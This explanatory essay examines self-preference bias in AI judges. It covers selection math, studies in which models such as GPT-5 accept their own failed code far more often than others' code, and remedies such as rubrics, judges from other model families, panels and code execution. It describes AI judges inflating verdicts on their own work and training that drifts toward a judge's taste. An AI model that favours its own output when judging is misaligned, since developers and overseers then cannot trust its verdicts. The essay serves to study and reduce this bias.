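Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a bonus that is positive if the answer resembles the judge's own work and negative if it doesn't. The bonus averages zero and has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies) of 1 point. Quality and resemblance vary independently, and both follow a bell curve. The judge scores many answers to the same question, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

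If q is the standard deviation of quality and r that of the bonus, the share of the winner's lead over the average answer that comes from resemblance is

share = r² / (q² + r²).

When q is 3 points and r is 1, the share is one tenth. The first three rows of the table follow this formula. In the last row, quality has a ceiling because each answer is equally likely to be right (10 points) or wrong (0 points). Each cell gives the points that come from resemblance, out of the winner's total lead.

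| Variation in quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 3 points | 0.5 of 4.9 (10%) | 0.8 of 7.9 (10%) | 1.0 of 10.3 (10%) |
| Standard deviation of 1 point | 1.1 of 2.2 (50%) | 1.8 of 3.5 (50%) | 2.3 of 4.6 (50%) |
| Standard deviation of 0.5 points | 1.4 of 1.7 (80%) | 2.2 of 2.8 (80%) | 2.9 of 3.6 (80%) |
| Right or wrong | 1.1 of 6.1 (18%) | 2.2 of 7.2 (31%) | 3.0 of 8.0 (38%) |

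The bonus is the same small size in every row, but it matters much more when the answers are close in quality. In the third row, the answer the biased judge picks from 100 is only 0.6 points better than average in true quality. An unbiased judge would have picked one 1.3 points better than average, so the bias removes more than half the benefit of writing 100 answers.

With bell curves, a larger batch increases the points from resemblance but not their share. The share grows in the last row because an answer can't be better than "right". A batch of 10 usually contains about five right answers, and a batch of 100 about 50. The judge can choose among the right answers only by resemblance.

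The kept answer in the last row is still almost always right. Selection does more harm when the judge makes the same mistake as the answer. If one answer in 100 contains an error that the judge also makes, and so gets top marks, the chance that a batch includes such an answer rises from 10% with 10 answers to 63% with 100.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit on the damage, which covers any kind of judging error as long as very large errors are rare. If K is the number of answers and v measures how widely the judge's errors vary, the judge's pick will on average fall short of the best answer available by no more than

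2√(2v ln K).

Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this limit by about 73%, so the possible loss keeps growing slowly with more searching.

Training could compound the effect. If a model learned to imitate the winners in the second row perfectly, one round of training with batches of 100 would move its average answer 1.8 points towards the judge's taste. Its answers might also become more uniform in quality, which would increase the share due to resemblance in the next round.

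AI judges struggle when answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare pairs of answers in both orders. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs and GPT-5 on 14%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, the rates rose to 25% and 44%. These rates don't measure a preference for resemblance, but they suggest that judges can't rely much on quality when choosing among one model's answers. Judges make this kind of choice when a developer generates many answers and keeps the best.

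### Criteria that a program can check

If self-preference came from vague standards, precise ones should remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this with 12 models that both wrote answers and judged them using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a criterion might be that the answer contains no commas. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was that the code passes a particular test. In both cases, a program determined whether the answer actually met each criterion, but the judges had to decide by reading.

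The next table shows how often six of the judges wrongly said that code had passed a LiveCodeBench test it had failed:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | False acceptance, own code | False acceptance, unrelated models' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% |
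| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, yet it was 20 times as likely to accept failed code when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5 is a strong programmer, and its few failures are harder to spot. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to accept its own failures. However, its bugs may have been harder to spot than the other model's, even on the same tests.

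GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to accept failures by the related model GPT-OSS 120B as failures by unrelated models. Shared errors would explain this well.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges accepted their own failed responses more often than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically significant for only two judges.

Among the most familiar quarter of answers, the nine open-weight judges in the study were still 1.48 times as likely to accept their own failures as other models' failures on LiveCodeBench, but they showed no self-preference on IFEval, where the ratio was 0.94. These answers are only loosely matched for familiarity, because a judge's own answers rarely fell outside that quarter and may still be the most familiar ones in it.

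Recognition seemed to matter more. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to identify. But this may again reflect models' tendency to claim work as their own when they think it is good. On IFEval, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to tell apart.

Many criteria require judgement. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, includes criteria on tone and on when to refer someone to emergency care. A program can't check these, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large models as a reference. After adjusting for how strict each judge was in general, they found that GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. The two Llama 4 judges showed no strong preference for themselves. A few points could change the order of leading models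 on a public ranking.

Using criteria can still help. On IFEval, judges favoured their own work much more when they compared two answers than when they checked answers against criteria. Feng and colleagues also had a judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16%. Fixed criteria can keep a judge's standards the same between answers, but they can't give it knowledge it lacks.

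### Separate choices on separate dimensions

Yang and colleagues tried splitting the verdict into parts. They compared 20 judges using answers to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers on a 10-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. Each judge saw its pairs in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

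LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs that included one. Its baseline, the rate at which it chose an answer designated in advance when neither was its own, was 43%. The difference between the two rates gives a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.229. A correction that assumes every judge favours itself would make a judge like Claude even more biased against its own answers.

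The baseline corrects for a judge's indecision but not for its general preferences, such as a liking for long answers. These preferences cancel out of the baseline because either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so a judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself. Seven of the 20 judges failed a basic competence test, which required them to choose the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores were far apart. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

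To reduce the bias, the researchers had the judge choose the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn. The answer chosen on at least three of the five wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway separate choices about accuracy and logic than a single general verdict.

This method cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four judges tested. Much of that average came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved by less than 20% on average. One of those three, Gemma 3 12B, had failed the competence test. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

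Judging each criterion separately probably helps little when the judge shares the solution's error. A judge that would average the cyclist's speeds will prefer Solution C's 25 km/h to the correct 24 on accuracy and logic, and perhaps on clarity too, which would give C three of the five votes. It is also unclear how the method affects a judge that underrates its own work, because all four judges in the test favoured their own.

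### A judge from another family

A different judge can catch errors that the original judge would miss even with better instructions. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers improved results most when they checked models from other families. But two models trained on the same specialist material may share useful knowledge as well as blind spots, and a judge without that training may lack both. Funders face the same trade-off when they exclude reviewers who work close to an applicant's field.

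Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. A related judge accepts 76 of the right solutions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. An unrelated judge that is weaker in the subject accepts 56 right solutions and 6 wrong ones. The unrelated judge accepts 4 fewer wrong solutions but rejects 20 more right ones. About 90% of the solutions it accepts are right, compared with 88% for the related judge. The unrelated judge is still the better choice if an undetected error would be very harmful and the model can easily try again.

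An unrelated model can also be worse at catching errors than the model that made them. In the LiveCodeBench results, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 58% of the failures in unrelated models' code, while GPT-5 accepted 38% of the failures in its own. These figures cover different failures, but they suggest that using Llama instead of GPT-5 to check GPT-5's code could let more bugs through. Models from different companies can also still make the same mistakes, since models are often trained on one another's output.

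Developers therefore need to compare how well candidate judges catch the errors of the model they want to check. A strong judge from another model family is probably the best choice, but few judges may be both unrelated to the strongest models and knowledgeable enough to check them.

### Panels and what they can't outvote

A panel may remove the need to rely on one outsider's knowledge. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge model with a jury of models from different families and combining their verdicts. If one judge favours its own family, the others can outvote it.

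How much a panel helps depends on how often its members make the same errors. Suppose J judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. As Afrin and Shihab set out, averaging their scores leaves this fraction of a single judge's error variance:

1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J.

If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.3, averaging five judges leaves 44% of a single judge's error variance, the same as averaging about 2.3 independent judges. A hundred judges are equivalent to only 3.3, because averaging doesn't remove the 30% of the variance they share.

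Disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal errors that all the judges share either. If every judge averages the cyclist's speeds, the panel will unanimously accept 25 km/h. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish a good answer from one that all the judges overrate to the same degree.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a majority vote of five judges from different model families was 4.2 times as likely to accept a failure in GPT-5's code as one in unrelated models' code. When GPT-5 judged alone, it was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so much of the remaining gap probably reflects bugs that are hard for most judges to detect. The panel also reduced this ratio for three of the other four members on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

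The researchers then examined criteria that all 12 writers had failed, so the right verdict was always "not met". The five judges still agreed more than chance would predict on which of these failures to mark as met, so they shared some mistakes. The researchers also suggest discarding criteria on which judges disagree. This lowered measured self-preference, but it would not remove mistakes that all the judges make.

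The researchers say the quality of the judges is the main reason panels reduce self-preference. The regression they cite doesn't show this, because it predicts the average self-preference of a panel's members when they judge alone. More accurate members had more self-preference.

Letting the judges talk to each other may make matters worse. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model judge a pair of answers and another criticise its verdict. The critic was encouraged to disagree, and the first judge then made the final decision. After one round, judges became more likely to change their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one, claimed that most people preferred one, or asked for reasoning first. For example, when the order was swapped, DeepSeek-V3 kept its verdict 82% of the time when judging alone and 72% of the time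 after one round of criticism.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as increased bias. But a judge would also do worse on these tests if its verdicts became less stable for any other reason, and a critic told to disagree could easily have that effect. Results were much closer to those of a single judge when one model read several independent verdicts and then chose among them or reached its own.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern. A panel of three weaker models gave 13% fewer inconsistent verdicts than its best member when the answers differed widely in quality, and 4% fewer when the answers were similar in quality. For three stronger models, the reductions were 7% and 2%. Debates among copies of one model mostly increased inconsistency, from 13% to 33% in the worst case. Neither team tested whether debating judges favour their own work.

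Choosing models for their differences might improve a panel. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write. They gave the models 100 open-ended prompts and compared the responses with a file compressor. If two texts take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns. To remove the effects of text length and the mix of characters, they scrambled each text, repeated the comparison, and subtracted the result. The remainder reflects the texts' order and structure.

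Models whose writing differed more in construction were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their responses. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors after controlling for differences in construction. The way a model constructs its text therefore gives some indication of the mistakes it will make elsewhere, which helps explain why style and shared errors are so hard to separate in judges.

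Tieman and Markou then formed groups of five models. Under a majority vote, groups chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other groups of equal ability. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6. The method needs no answer key and no information about how the models were trained. But the models were answering questions themselves, and nobody has shown that groups chosen this way are better at judging other models' work.

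### Running the code or checking the proof

In the LiveCodeBench experiment, the researchers knew which code had failed because they had run it. A developer who runs GPT-5's code doesn't need the model's opinion on whether it passes a test. Resemblance can't affect the result because the computer executes code the same way whoever wrote it.

Formal proof checking also prevents an overseer's trust in its own style from affecting whether a proof's steps are accepted. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how confident the tone or how dense the notation is.

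Someone still has to choose what to check, and code can pass every test yet fail on a case that nobody tested. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may overlook the same case in both, and a related judge may approve the tests because it overlooks that case too.

Formal proofs have the same weakness. A proof assistant would accept a proof that (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 because the arithmetic is correct, but Solution C's mistake is treating that number as the cyclist's average speed. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, and an overseer who would also average the speeds may approve the wrong statement. Checking the statement is usually less work than checking a long proof, so people can put more effort into it.

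Overseers have no such check for much of what they judge, including medical advice, research plans and whether an agent's actions were justified, but they can still require evidence for particular claims. A judge can look up a cited passage, repeat a measurement or, as in the medical image study, tie its verdict to a specific detail in the picture. The judge must still decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but a familiar argument can influence less of the verdict.

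The evidence may also be unreliable. Afrin and Shihab show that if researchers measure a panel's errors against one imperfect reference, random errors in the reference look exactly like errors that the whole panel shares. They suggest using two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the panel. Two closely related models would be a poor choice, since they may be wrong in the same places.

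### What to report about a judge

A judge's overall accuracy can hide the failures that matter most. GPT-5 was 97% accurate on LiveCodeBench even though it accepted 38% of its own failed solutions, because there were only 337 of these among tens of thousands of verdicts. A developer that uses a judge to accept, rank or train a model should report at least three things besides overall accuracy.

The first is how the judge is related to the model it judges. They might be the same model, two versions of it, or two models from one company. One may have been trained on the other's output, or both on a third model's. The developer should also say whether the model judges its own actions in the same conversation or a fresh copy judges them, since Khullar and colleagues found that this can change the verdict. Outsiders often can't find this out themselves.

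The developer should also report the judge's false acceptance rate on that model's errors, because its rate on a general benchmark could be much lower, as it was for GPT-5. The report should include the number of errors tested, since a small sample leaves the rate uncertain. On IFEval, GPT-5 accepted 7 of its own 32 failures, or 22%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%. The developer should also report the share of right answers that the judge accepts, because a judge that rejected everything would never accept an error. Qwen3 235B had low false acceptance on LiveCodeBench but only 65% overall accuracy, so it must have rejected a lot of working code.

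If the judge will pick the best of 100 answers, the test should include wrong answers that the same judge has already picked over 99 others. Errors chosen at random will usually be easier to catch.

Finally, the developer should show an unrelated judge's results on the same answers. It helps to include errors by a third model that is unrelated to either judge, as in this invented example of false acceptance rates:

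| Judge | Errors by the model under review | Errors by a third model |
|---|---|---|
| Related judge | 40% | 10% |
| Unrelated judge | 15% | 12% |

The related judge is slightly stricter than the unrelated judge on the third model's errors, so general leniency doesn't readily explain the first column. The reviewed model's errors are somewhat harder to catch, since the unrelated judge accepts 3 points more of them than of the third model's. The related judge accepts 30 points more, and harder errors don't readily explain the other 27. That gap could come from shared mistakes or from the judge's preference for its own style. Either way, the developer would know that this judge needs help with this model.
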